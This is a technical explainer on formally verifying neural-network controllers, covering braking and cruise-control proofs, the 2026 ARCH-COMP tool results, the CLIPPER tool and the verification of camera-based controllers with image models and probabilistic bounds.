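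The same thing can happen even when nothing is random. Suppose the detector is perfect, gentle braking is only 1 metre per second squared, and the car again starts 20 metres away. With one-second steps, the results are as follows.

| Starting speed (m/s) | Distance after each second (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 13, 7, 2 | stops |
| 8 | 12, 5, −1 | crashes |
| 9 | 11, 3 | stops |
| 10 | 10, 1 | stops |
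| 11 | 9, −1 | crashes |

A search that raised the speed one unit at a time would correctly stop at 7, but a bisection that tested single speeds might find 10 safe and never test 8.

Cleaveland and colleagues examined a small model of their braking system to see how common such exceptions are. For 15 of 17 pairs of states, the state they expected to be safer was always at least as safe. The other two pairs were probably near points where the controller changes its braking. Their controller follows simple rules with three braking levels, whereas the networks in the 2019 study have 160 hidden units and may change behaviour at many more points. Without a proof that safety changes only once, an engineer has to check every interval.

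### From a proved range to an operating limit

Tran and colleagues did check every interval in their second case, the cruise-control problem from the first section. For four networks with 20 units per layer, they divided the lead car's starting positions, from 90 to 110 metres, into ten 2-metre intervals and attempted a separate proof for each interval.

| Hidden layers | Positions proved safe (m) | Positions undecided (m) | Total time |
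|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92–110 | 90–92 | 38 minutes |
| 5 | 90–110 | none | 51 minutes |
| 7 | 96–110 | 90–96 | 80 minutes |
| 10 | 100–110 | 90–100 | 7.7 hours |

They also ran random simulations to look for counterexamples and found none when the lead car started between 70 and 110 metres away, but all four networks failed for some starts between 65 and 70 metres.

For the ten-layer network, the lowest position proved safe is therefore 100 metres, and the nearest known failure is somewhere between 65 and 70. Between 70 and 100 metres, the network might always be safe, or it might fail from starting conditions that the simulations missed. Better proofs could lower the 100-metre limit, and a better search for counterexamples could find failures closer to it. The simulations were necessary because the 2019 algorithm could only return "safe" or "uncertain". VeriVITAL's *NNV*, the tool's current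 documentation, lists "unsafe" as a third possible result.

An operating limit has to be based on the distances proved safe. The following car starts at a position between 10 and 11 metres, so the smallest proved distance between the cars is 89 metres for the ten-layer network and 79 for the five-layer one. Rounding up, an engineer could allow the networks to take over at distances of at least 90 and 80 metres, up to the tested maximum of 100. No simulation failed above 60 metres, but a limit set there would rely on simulations instead of a proof. Even the proved limits apply only when the following car travels at 30 to 30.2 metres per second, the lead car travels at 32 to 32.2, and the lead car brakes as the model assumes.

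The braking table can be used in the same way, provided that each proof covered all the lower speeds. If the car's sensors always detect an obstacle by the time it is 62 metres away, the table allows 19 metres per second. If the distance reading could be off by 3 metres, the obstacle might be only 59 metres away, which is in the next band, where the limit is 15 metres per second. If the speedometer could also be off by 1 metre per second, the displayed speed should not exceed 14 metres per second, or about 50 km/h. Narrower bands would avoid much of this reduction, because the table gives an obstacle at 59 metres the same limit as one at 50.

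These margins only ensure that the engineer reads the right row of the table. The network also receives the wrong distance and may brake too late, so the proof itself has to include the sensor error.

### Including friction, mass and sensor error in the proof

An analyst can include an unknown constant by adding it to the state. Suppose the distance sensor has a constant error of b metres. The state becomes (d, v, b), b stays the same at every step, and the network receives d + b. If b ranges from −3 to 3, one successful proof covers every error in that range. The equations remain linear, so the star-set method needs no change.

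Friction and mass are harder to include because they multiply or divide other quantities. If the road reduces the braking by an unknown factor m, the speed changes by m × u/15, and the product of two uncertain quantities is not linear. Tran and colleagues extend their method to such plants by using another tool, CORA, to enclose the motion between commands. They needed this extension for the cruise control, whose equations include a friction term of 0.0001 times the square of the speed. To cover a range of friction coefficients, they could replace 0.0001 with a seventh state variable that never changes.

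Each added constant makes the search longer. With five bands of friction, the estimated 143 proofs for the braking table would become 715, which would take about 21 hours of computing. Drawing a box after each step would also lose the link between friction and speed, so the analysis would include combinations that can't occur, such as the low speeds reached on a dry road with the poor braking of a wet one. If the car can't measure the friction, it has to use the lowest of the five limits.

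A proof that fixes such constants can give a misleading limit. On a road where braking is half as strong, a full stop from 26 metres per second takes 54 metres instead of 27, and the 2019 table doesn't show whether the network would start braking early enough. Training can have the same problem. Prebet and colleagues found that their highway simulator assumed maximum braking power, although their safety rule allowed for weaker brakes. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017), which analysed emergency braking without neural networks, explicitly states that its proof for cars slower than 17 metres per second holds for given braking profiles and reaction times.

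More recent work builds the uncertainty into the design of the controller. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) trained a controller together with a function V that assigns a number to each state, somewhat like an energy. They then used α,β-CROWN to prove that no allowed disturbance or modelling error can take the system from a state with V at most ρ to one with V above ρ. A system that starts in the region where V is at most ρ therefore stays there indefinitely.

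The allowed error can be a fraction of some signal, such as the command. With a bound of 0.25, the plant may respond with anything from 0.75 to 1.25 times the command. The fraction may change at every step, so the proof also covers any constant fraction within the bound.

Junnarkar and colleagues find a large region by bisecting on ρ, using both proof attempts and a quick search for counterexamples. The result is valid even if provability changes more than once as ρ increases, because each successful proof covers the whole region up to that ρ. At worst, the search misses a larger provable region. The certified regions were up to 78 times as large as those from a method they derived for comparison, which replaces every nonlinearity with a quadratic bound.

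*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) also trains a controller to enlarge its "safe operating region", which covers both starting states and operating scenarios. The guarantees are statistical, so they can't rule out a rare failure inside the region.

Sometimes an analyst can prove that safety changes in only one direction. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, verified a network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. In their model, a patient has three constants: the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and the volume in which it spreads. A dose D raises the concentration by at most D × m, where m depends only on these constants. If the current concentration is c, the network's dose must satisfy

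c + m × dose ≤ the safe limit.

Sirman and colleagues used the proof assistant Rocq to prove that this condition keeps the concentration within the limit for any number of doses, as long as each dose has time to peak before the next. The proof covers patients with different constants, but the researchers check the network separately for each patient.

One check could cover a whole range of patients, because the formula for m shows that m always rises with faster absorption, slower elimination or a smaller volume. If the network's doses are safe for the combination that gives the highest m, they are safe for every combination in the range. The check would also have to cover every value of the network's other inputs, which include weight, age, temperature and white blood cell count. Sirman and colleagues fix the last two at their initial values, reasoning that the condition concerns only the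 concentration. But both change during treatment and can alter the dose, so a check at the initial values doesn't cover later doses.

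## The 2026 verification competition: what tools reported when they could not decide

The speed limits that Tran and colleagues proved for the braking car depended partly on their tool, and another tool might have proved higher ones. The ARCH-COMP competition lets researchers compare several tools on the same problems and hardware. For the 2026 neural-controller category, Sasaki and colleagues report results for four tools on 12 problems. Some problems have several controllers or starting conditions, so there are 23 cases in all.

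| Tool | Verified | Falsified | Unknown | No entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 | 17 |

Only five of the 68 entries are "unknown", but some of the 24 missing entries are also failed attempts. For example, JuliaReach's table leaves out a navigation controller that JuliaReach's developers say they could not verify. In the report on the 2025 competition, Manzanas Lopez (2025) says that the result was "unknown" for every problem missing from the table of a fifth tool, NNV. Other gaps may mean that nobody tried. CROWN-Reach has no entry for a spacecraft-docking problem, with no explanation.

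### Confirming a violation

When a simulated run seems to break the requirement, CORA repeats it with reachability analysis, starting from that run's single starting state instead of the full starting set. This produces a thin tube that certainly contains the true motion. If the whole width of the tube is outside the permitted region at some moment, the violation is real.

In one problem, an aeroplane's sideways position has to stay between −1 and 1. If a simulation puts it at 1.02 with a guaranteed error of at most 0.005, the true position is between 1.015 and 1.025, which confirms the violation. If the error could be as large as 0.05, the true position might be 0.97, which is within the limits, so the tool has to repeat the calculation more precisely.

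The tube usually stays thin because the network receives almost exactly one input, so the analysis can't pair a state with the wrong command. JuliaReach took 1.9 seconds to confirm a violation for the aeroplane. Its developers started every uncertain variable at its highest value, and the aeroplane left the permitted region within 0.7 seconds of simulated time.

CROWN-Reach looks for violations by simulation, and Sasaki and colleagues don't describe rechecking them with sets. This makes little difference to the 2026 results, because CORA also falsified all seven cases that CROWN-Reach falsified. Five of these are vertical collision-avoidance cases, in which a formula gives the state at each one-second step, so the only errors in a simulation are rounding errors.

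A "falsified" verdict applies to a controller together with its requirement. One problem has two controllers, named "more robust" and "less robust", for a double pendulum, which is two rods joined end to end with a motor at each joint. The tools falsified the more robust one. That controller must keep both angles and both angular speeds between −1.5 and 1.5, whereas the less robust one must keep them between −1.7 and 2, but for longer.

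### "Unknown" describes an attempt

CORA reported "unknown" after 5.6 seconds for the less robust double-pendulum controller. Two other tools proved the controller safe under the model by dividing the starting set, in which all four variables range from 1 to 1.3.

| Tool | Division of the starting set | Time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | none reported | 5.6 seconds | unknown |
| CROWN-Reach | 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 225 subsets | 67 seconds | verified |
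| JuliaReach | 2 × 2 × 3 × 6 = 72 boxes | 14 minutes | verified |

JuliaReach took about 11 seconds per box, and CROWN-Reach averaged 0.3 seconds per subset. JuliaReach's boxes were three times as large, so it needed fewer of them but had to analyse each one more precisely. CROWN-Reach made its finest cuts in the angles, dividing the range of each into five parts, while JuliaReach made its finest cuts in the second rod's angular speed, dividing that range into six.

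CORA might have succeeded with more time. Its developers say they chose settings that balance precision against computing time, and on the navigation problem they let it repeatedly split the starting set for almost seven minutes. CROWN-Reach likewise reported "unknown" after 6.5 seconds on the problem of balancing a pole on a moving cart, although its developers let it run for 58 minutes on the quadrotor problem.

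The verdict also doesn't show how close an attempt came. If CROWN-Reach had proved 224 of its 225 double-pendulum subsets, coverage would have been 99.6%, but the result would still have been listed as "unknown". An engineer would learn more from a list of the unproved subsets.

### Proofs for part of the starting set

In three cases, the developers did report a partial result. They shrank the starting set until the proof succeeded.

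| Problem | Tool | What the proof covers | Share of the volume | Entry in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | JuliaReach | 1% of the width in six variables | 0.01⁶, or one trillionth | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | JuliaReach | half the width in two of four variables | 0.5², or 25% | unknown |
| Cart-pole | CORA | 40% of the width in four variables | 0.4⁴, or 2.56% | verified, with an asterisk |

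The tables mark these results inconsistently. CORA gets a tick for proving 2.56% of the cart-pole set, with an asterisk explained only in the text. JuliaReach proved 25% of the docking set, but its entry is "unknown". JuliaReach's two entries seem to combine a verdict on the full set with the time for the smaller one. The quadrotor entry is "unknown" after 9.5 seconds, and according to the text, the proof for the smaller set took 10 seconds. If these are the same run, the table doesn't show how long the attempt on the full set took.

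The quadrotor has to climb to a height of about 1 metre and stay there. Its starting position can vary by 0.4 metres either way along each axis, and its three speeds by 0.4 metres per second. JuliaReach's proof allows only 4 millimetres either way. Filling the starting set would take a trillion boxes of that size, and analysing them one after another, at 9.5 seconds each, would take about 300,000 years. But CORA proved the full set in 33 seconds, and CROWN-Reach did so with 1,024 subsets. JuliaReach's proved region is therefore small because its analysis is imprecise, not because starts outside the region are dangerous.

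For the docking problem, no tool proved the full set. The spacecraft's speed has to stay below a limit that falls as it gets closer to its target:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance, in metres per second and metres.

The spacecraft starts between 70 and 106 metres along each of two axes, with a speed along each axis of up to 0.28 in either direction. At the nearest corner, 99 metres away, the speed limit is 0.403. The fastest start has a speed of 0.396, less than 2% below that limit, so even a slightly loose set can cause a false alarm.

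JuliaReach's smaller set keeps all the positions but halves the range of speeds. The fastest starting speed is then 0.198, which is within the limit at any distance. The proof covers a quarter of the full set's volume but leaves out the most difficult starts. Four boxes of the same size would cover the full set, and JuliaReach's developers used many more on other problems, so the narrow margin is probably a bigger obstacle than the size of the set.

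Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the requirement, the only nonlinear one in the competition. This is probably not the whole explanation, because CORA's developers report that their computed set "explodes over time", and a set that grows so fast would violate a linear limit too. The controller may well be safe. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) reports that the controller passed every sampled run from a larger starting set but remained unverified, while three purpose-built controllers were certified over that set.

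The cart-pole is hard for a different reason. The network sends a command every 0.02 seconds, and the requirement covers the period from 8 to 10 seconds, so the analysis has to follow 500 commands, compared with 50 in the cruise-control problem. By the end, the cart's position, the pole's angle and its angular speed all have to be within 0.001 of zero, which leaves little room for overestimation. CORA's proof for the smaller set took almost four minutes. Dividing the full set into three along each of its four variables would give 81 boxes of about that size, and proving them all would take roughly five hours if the outer boxes were no harder than the central one.

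The four returning tools reported the same verdict in every case in 2026 as in 2025, and the three smaller starting sets were also the same. JuliaReach became much faster on some problems, cutting its double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14, but proved no additional cases. According to Manzanas Lopez, the returning tools had proved only one more case in 2025 than in 2024.

### Four descent rates in vertical collision avoidance

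The competition also includes a version of VerticalCAS with smaller networks than those Teuber and colleagues analysed. The ownship starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder, descending towards it at one of four rates. The two aircraft must be more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten one-second steps.

After most advisories, the model lets the pilot choose among three accelerations. Some tools can't follow every choice efficiently, so the rules let them always use either the middle acceleration or the "worst" one, which brings the aircraft closest together.

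| Starting climb rate (ft/s) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | verified | verified |
| −22.5 | verified | falsified |
| −25.5 | falsified | falsified |
| −28.5 | falsified | falsified |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agree on all eight cases. JuliaReach attempted only the middle acceleration and got the same four verdicts.

A short calculation explains the pattern. Suppose the network immediately tells the pilot to stop descending or to climb. If the ownship starts 129 feet above the intruder, descends at v feet per second and accelerates upwards at a, the separation after t seconds is

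129 − vt + at²/2.

For these advisories, the middle acceleration is 9.4 feet per second squared and the worst is 8.05. At a descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, the smallest separation at any step is 102.8 feet with the middle acceleration and 97.7 feet with the worst. By this formula, the highest safe descent rate is about 23.7 feet per second with the middle acceleration and 21.7 with the worst.

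At 25.5 feet per second, no network could pass, because even the strongest acceleration in the model, a third of gravity, leaves a separation of only 99.5 feet after two seconds. The "falsified" verdicts at the two fastest rates therefore don't reflect the quality of the network. They don't mean a near collision either, because the encounter starts 25 seconds before the aircraft come close horizontally, and the last check is 15 seconds before they do.

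At 22.5 with the worst acceleration, the verdict applies to only some starting altitudes. If the pilot keeps accelerating upwards as in the formula, the ownship fails when it starts 129 feet above the intruder but passes when it starts 133 feet above. The dividing line is at about 131.3 feet, so more than 40% of the starting altitudes would be safe.

As with the braking car's speeds, the results for four rates don't prove anything about the rates between them. The network might give a different first advisory at 21 than at 19.5 or 22.5, and then the formula wouldn't apply.

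The original requirement also covers every choice the pilot could make, so the "verified" result at 22.5 is misleading, since the worst acceleration leads to a violation. The proof at 19.5 is also incomplete. The "worst" rule picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest at each step, but a pilot who varies the acceleration changes the network's inputs and perhaps its later advice. Some mixture of accelerations might therefore be worse than either rule.

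### Different control loops under the same name

immrax's results are hard to compare with the others because it analyses a different controller. In most of these problems, the network sends a command at fixed intervals and the plant follows it until the next one arrives. immrax instead assumes that the network updates its command continuously.

For a single pendulum, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the sampled controller brings the angle into the required range within half a second and keeps it there until one second. immrax's developers found a starting state from which the continuously updated controller takes longer. Both results can be correct because the two controllers update differently. immrax's proof for the cruise control was the fastest of the four at 0.12 seconds, but it also covers the continuously updated controller, so it doesn't show that the sampled one is safe.

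For the attitude-control problem, which involves turning a rigid body such as a satellite, immrax's table lists the result as "falsified", but its developers write that they verified the requirement. The 2025 report contains the same mismatch, and its summary treats the result as a counterexample. The problem description adds to the confusion by giving the aim as showing that the requirement does *not* hold, although the other three tools proved that it does. The competition's code is public, so rerunning immrax could settle whether the table or the developers' text is right.

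The model of the physics can also change a verdict. The competition's rules for a discrete-time version use Euler's method, which assumes that each variable keeps changing at its current rate until the next step. In one problem, TORA, a rotating weight steers a cart on a spring. A frictionless spring keeps swinging equally far, but with Euler steps of half a second, the swing grows by 12% per step and triples in five seconds. Two TORA requirements that CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved in continuous time fail in this version, and so does the single-pendulum requirement.

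### CLIPPER: bounding the physics and the network together

These discrete-time results come from *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026), which introduced a tool called CLIPPER. Many tools bound the network and the physical equations by separate methods, which can lose part of the link between states and commands. CLIPPER converts the physical equations into a form that a neural-network verifier can handle, so one calculation covers both.

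The drag on a car, for example, depends on v², where v is the car's speed, here between 0 and 2. CLIPPER first encloses the curve v² between two chains of straight segments that meet at chosen grid points, here v = 0, 1 and 2. The upper chain can join the points on the curve at these speeds, where v² is 0, 1 and 4. The lower chain can be the upper chain moved down by 0.25, the largest gap between the upper chain and the curve.

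A neural-network verifier needs a single line on each side. CLIPPER picks a slope and shifts the line until it clears the chain at every grid point. With a slope of 2, the upper line is 2v and the lower line is 2v − 1.25, so the gap is 1.25. Any slope gives a valid bound, and CLIPPER adjusts the slopes to tighten the bounds.

If the bounds are still too loose, CLIPPER can cut the range at a grid point. For speeds from 0 to 1, the lines become v and v − 0.25. For speeds from 1 to 2, they become 3v − 2 and 3v − 2.25. The gap between the lines is 0.25 on both halves, a fifth of what it was.

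CLIPPER links the physics and the network into one large graph, with a copy of both for each time step, so it can carry linear bounds through many steps at once. When a proof fails, it splits the problem by either cutting the range of a state variable at any time step or fixing whether a unit in the network is active. It picks the split that it estimates will tighten the final bound the most.

Cutting a state in the middle of a run is less common. CLIPPER, for example, can separate runs in which a car is fast after 15 steps from those in which it is slow, even if their starting states were almost the same. A test on two of the competition's problems compared allowing cuts at later steps with cutting only the starting set, dividing the work into 96 pieces in both cases. Allowing later cuts made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume and took 15% to 25% longer.

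On the competition problems, CLIPPER never split a unit of the network. Akinwande and colleagues explain that most of the error came from the physics. For a car model whose controller has 500 units, only seven could be either active or inactive in the first pass. Cutting the range of a state also narrows the network's input, so these cuts tightened both sets of bounds.

CLIPPER was tested on 12 discrete-time cases from the 2025 competition. Random simulation indicated that four of the requirements don't hold. CLIPPER proved six of the other eight, and at least one other tool also proved each of those six. The last two, the quadrotor and the docking problem, were inconclusive for every tool that could attempt them, including CORA, which had proved the full quadrotor set in continuous time. The tests left out the double pendulum, the cart-pole and VerticalCAS, so CLIPPER didn't settle any of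 the competition's open problems.

One of the six proofs doesn't match the problem as described. In this TORA problem, the cart's position must stay between −2 and 2, and the system is simulated with Euler steps of one second. At the middle of the starting set, the position is 0.65 and the velocity is −0.65, so the position after one, two and three steps is about 0, −1.3 and −2.7. The third value is outside the limit, and the controller has too little influence on the cart to prevent this. The actual test probably used shorter steps or different equations.

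CLIPPER's clearest advantage is over two older tools that also analyse the physics and the network together. These tools turn the whole loop into a mixed-integer program, which restricts them to small ReLU networks, and they could attempt only four of the 12 cases. On the car model, the faster of the two took 3,941 seconds, CLIPPER took 79, and CORA, which uses a different approach, took 13.

CLIPPER did settle some undecided cells in another problem, a car that brakes for an obstacle using simulated camera images. An earlier analysis by Cai, Fan and Bak had divided the car's distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided. CLIPPER's developers proved 1,116 of these safe, which left 2,752.

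One of three methods accounts for 1,105 of the 1,116 newly proved cells. It appears to be the simplest, which ignores the network's decisions. The network's output can never make the car speed up, and drag slows the car a little at every step. If drag alone would stop the car before it reached the obstacle, the cell is safe whatever the network does. Most of the new proofs therefore seem to have required a better argument about the car rather than a closer analysis of its neural network.

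## Controllers that steer from camera images

The braking car in CLIPPER's last test has no distance sensor, so its network has to estimate the distance to the obstacle from a camera image. In the control loops covered so far, the state fixed the network's input, apart from any sensor error. An image also depends on the sun, the weather and whatever else is in view, so a proof has to cover every image the camera could record in each state. No equation describes that set. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) points out that even defining it is hard, because many arrays of pixel values aren't valid images of anything.

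Analysts often replace the camera with an image model, a second neural network that takes in the state and a few extra numbers, called latents, and outputs an image. Changing the latents gives different images of the same state. The image model and the controller together form one network with few inputs, and existing tools can bound its outputs. But the results cover only images the image model can produce. If the real camera records something else, the system may still crash from a starting cell that was proved safe.

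### An aircraft on a runway

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) introduced this approach with a light aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second. A network takes an image from a wing camera, shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels, and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A simple formula then sets the steering from these estimates. The image model is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from the training images. The 10,000 training images came from a flight simulator and showed a single 200-metre stretch of runway.

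Katz and colleagues divided the states, up to 11 metres from the centreline and 30 degrees off course, into 16,384 cells. They published a map of the cells they proved safe but did not give a percentage. The aircraft provably stays on the runway from any starting position on it if its heading error is reasonably small. The unproved cells on the runway are near the edges, with the aircraft pointing outwards. The runway ends 10 metres from the centreline, so about 9% of the state space lies off it and at most about 91% could be proved safe by any method.

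They also proved that an aircraft starting on the runway within 10 degrees of the right heading ends up near the centreline within 16 seconds. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, later shrank this final region from 661 cells to 383 by analysing the networks and the aircraft's motion together, which keeps each state linked to its own steering command. They then shrank it to 240 cells by following the aircraft for two steps at a time before rounding the result outwards to whole cells.

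### Why the braking car was harder

Cai and colleagues also created the braking problem. A car travelling at up to 30 metres per second starts up to 60 metres from a stationary vehicle and has to stop before reaching it. One network uses a 32-by-32-pixel image to estimate the distance, and another uses the estimate and the true speed to set the brakes, 20 times a second. The distances and speeds are divided into 10,000 cells, each covering 0.6 metres and 0.3 metres per second.

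Rounding to whole cells caused most of the failed proofs. A car moving at 0.3 metres per second covers 1.5 centimetres in one step, but the analysis rounds its new position outwards to cells 60 centimetres long. In the analysis, the car can therefore move a whole cell closer at every step until it reaches the obstacle. When Cai and colleagues rounded after every step, they couldn't prove any cell safe, even with the car almost stationary and 60 metres away. When they rounded after every third step, they proved 2,669 cells safe and left 3,868 undecided, which CLIPPER later worked on. Making the controller act less often also helped, because the car moves farther between roundings. At five decisions a second, only 3.5% of the cells stayed undecided, although the car braked slightly worse.

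### The 2026 world-model study

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) settled every cell of this problem with the original GAN. They then attempted a colour version with their own image model.

Their image model is a world model, a network that learns to predict what an environment looks like. It first turns the state into a coarse 4-by-4 grid of features and doubles the resolution three times. The latents z then adjust the result twice, once near the end and once in the final image, by replacing each value h with

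(1 + γ(z)) × h + β(z),

where γ and β are linear functions that the model learns. The state thus determines where things appear, while the latents mostly affect brightness and colour. The colour model has one latent, the height of the sun, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. A GAN's latents have no such meaning, so a proof that covers a range of them doesn't correspond to any clear range of conditions.

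Akinwande and colleagues trained the colour model on frames from 150 drives in the CARLA simulator. The model has about 29,000 parameters. The GAN for the same task has 3.86 million, and the verification problem it produced did not fit in their graphics processor's memory.

Their procedure has six steps:

1. Split the starts into the same 10,000 cells.
2. Search each cell for violations by simulating 5,000 random combinations of starts and latents, followed by a more targeted search. Recompute any collision in more precise arithmetic.
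3. Run a forward analysis of the other cells, bounding the possible images, then the commands, then the next states. A cell is proved if the car certainly stops before the distance reaches zero.
4. Refine the analysis by adjusting the lines that bound each part of the network and splitting the cell into up to 36 pieces, all of which have to pass. Three difficult cells needed a finer split, into up to 144.
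5. Apply symbolic analysis, which treats several time steps as one large network and so keeps track of how they depend on each other.
6. Apply backward analysis, which starts from the collision states and tries to show that the car can't reach them from the last set that the forward analysis computed.

| | Greyscale, 2024 analysis | Greyscale, 2026 analysis | Colour, 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
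| Image model | GAN | the same GAN | world model |
| Proved | 26.7% | 65.4% | 46.8% |
| Violation found | 34.6% | 34.6% | 35.0% |
| Undecided | 38.7% | 0% | 18.3% |
| Hours on one graphics processor | 374 | 1,043 | 550 |

The 2024 time is only roughly comparable, because Cai and colleagues give it for a controller that acts ten times a second. The new procedure took less than 10 hours to prove the 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had proved, and about 1,030 hours on the rest. In the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues haven't yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells. They estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 hours in total.

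The colour version also has a simpler vision network than the original benchmark. The original's network uses attention, an operation that verifiers bound poorly. In a separate test with a 10-hour limit, the procedure proved 120 cells with the simpler network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. However, the attention network was more accurate, with an average error of 17 centimetres in its distance estimates, compared with 38 for the simpler network.

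### How much of the result depends on the images

In the greyscale version, backward analysis proved 3,774 cells safe, forward analysis 2,208, refinement 551 and symbolic analysis only three. Backward analysis probably relied on the same fact as most of CLIPPER's new proofs, that the car slows down even without braking. The modelled car decelerates at 2.53 metres per second squared without braking and 7.93 with full braking. By a rough calculation from these figures, about 3,780 cells are safe even if the network never brakes. That is very close to the 3,774 that backward analysis proved, so those proofs probably didn't depend on the images.

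By the same calculation, about 3,310 cells contain a start from which even immediate full braking would end in a collision. The network therefore affects the verdict in only about 2,910 cells. In the greyscale version, it is safe in about 95% of them. In the colour version, the analysis has settled 82% of all cells. If those include every cell where the network doesn't affect the verdict, the analysis has settled only a little over a third of the 2,910.

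The greyscale proofs also cover very little variation in the images. The GAN has four latents, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, but both analyses restrict each one to between −0.01 and 0.01. A random draw would put all four in that range about four times in a billion. The complete greyscale result therefore covers little more than one image per distance. The colour result covers every height of the sun and lets the sun jump to a new height at every step. Real sunlight doesn't do this, so the extra freedom can only make a proof harder, and it could make a cell look unsafe because of a run that would never happen.

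### Marking a whole cell unsafe

Akinwande and colleagues mark a whole cell of starting states unsafe after one confirmed collision, although other states in the cell may be safe. The region marked unsafe is therefore larger than the true unsafe region, but every starting state in the proved region is safe under the model.

A collision is unavoidable from about 32% of the state space, and the grid cells that contain those states cover about 33%. With a 10-by-10 grid, the cells would cover 42%. An engineer who needs the safe starting states lost in these cells can split the cells along the border between safe and unsafe states, as in the aircraft collision-avoidance study.

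### From a yes or no to a probability

The word "stochastic" in the study's title refers to the variation in the images. The study doesn't calculate probabilities. Its proofs must hold for every permitted latent, so a single image that leads to a crash prevents a proof, however unlikely that image is.

An analyst who knows how often the vision network makes each mistake can instead calculate an upper limit on the probability of failure. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this for a braking car with an object detector in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*. They divided the distance to the obstacle into ranges and used test data to estimate how often the detector notices the obstacle in each range, without modelling the images themselves. A probabilistic model checker, a type of program, then calculated the limit from these estimates and the car's equations.

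Suppose the car's detector has two chances to spot an obstacle, one at 30 to 40 metres and one at 20 to 30. The car stops in time if the detector spots the obstacle either time, and crashes otherwise. Because the detector can miss both times, a yes-or-no analysis can't prove the car safe.

An engineer tests the detector on 300 images from each range. It misses the obstacle in 15 of the farther images and in none of the nearer ones. The true miss rates could be higher than these results suggest, so the engineer calculates the highest rate that would still give so few misses 2.5% of the time. For the nearer range, this is the rate p for which

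(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.025,

which is about 1.2%. The same method gives 8.1% for the farther range. Each limit has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low, so the engineer can be at least 95% confident in both together. The probability of a crash is then at most 0.081 × 0.012, or about one in 1,000.

These limits apply to the average miss rate in each range, but the detector may miss more often at the far end of a range than at the near end. To account for this, Cleaveland and colleagues fit a curve to the data and add the change in the curve across each range to that range's limit. If the change is 4 percentage points for the farther range and 1 for the nearer, the combined limit becomes 0.121 × 0.022, or about one in 370.

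### What the probability is taken over

The one in 370 is a probability over the images that the car might receive on a run from a given start, assuming that lighting, weather and noise vary as they did in the test images. The start is fixed, and the limit holds even for the worst start that the calculation covers. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves more generally that the highest failure probability computed for a cell is an upper limit for every state in it, so the limit can be used for a cell that a yes-or-no analysis leaves undecided. The 95% is a separate probability over the engineer's random choice of test images. If the engineer repeated the test many times, at least 95% of the resulting pairs of limits would be correct.

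The calculation also assumes that a miss at the first look doesn't make a miss at the second more likely, though fog could cause both. Without this assumption, the engineer can only conclude that the chance of missing both times is at most the chance of a miss at the second look, which is 2.2%. Cleaveland and colleagues make a similar assumption in their model, where the chance of detection at each step depends only on the car's current state.

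Other methods treat the starts as random too. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) record runs from random starts and use the vision network's errors in them to set limits for a reachability analysis. In the simplest version, each of 199 runs gets one error score, and the 190th-smallest becomes the limit. A new run's score then has at least a 95% chance of staying within that limit. But this probability is an average over the starts, so a small group of starts that comes up less than 5% of the time could exceed the limit on every run.

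A low guaranteed probability of success can also result from a coarse analysis. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) analysed a simulated vehicle that has to reach a target using noisy estimates of the target's position. The guaranteed probability of success was 3.6% when they divided the area into squares one unit wide, and 99.98% when the squares were half a unit wide.

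### Worst-case errors instead of images

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, assume that the network's estimates are wrong by at most a fixed amount, and that the errors take the most harmful values within that limit at every moment. They use neither an image model nor probabilities.

Let l(x) be the distance from state x to failure, such as the distance to the edge of the runway. Hamilton-Jacobi analysis computes a value V for each state, the smallest distance that the worst errors could cause before time runs out. At the end of the period, V equals l. Working backwards in short time steps,

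V(x) now = the smaller of l(x) and the lowest V that any permitted error could lead to at the next step.

A start is safe if V is above zero, and the value shows by how much.

Lin and colleagues applied this to an aircraft that uses the steering rule Katz and colleagues analysed. Evaluating V on a grid of about a million states took less than two seconds. They set the error limits wide enough to include a chosen share of a vision network's errors on test images. With limits that include up to 99.68% of those errors, an aircraft that starts on the centreline pointing straight ahead provably stays on the runway for 20 seconds.

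The 99.68% figure applies to individual images, so it isn't the chance that a whole run is safe. If the aircraft uses one new image a second, and each has an independent 0.32% chance of causing an error beyond the limits, about 6% of 20-second runs would contain at least one such error. The proof doesn't apply to those runs, although the aircraft might well stay on the runway in most of them.

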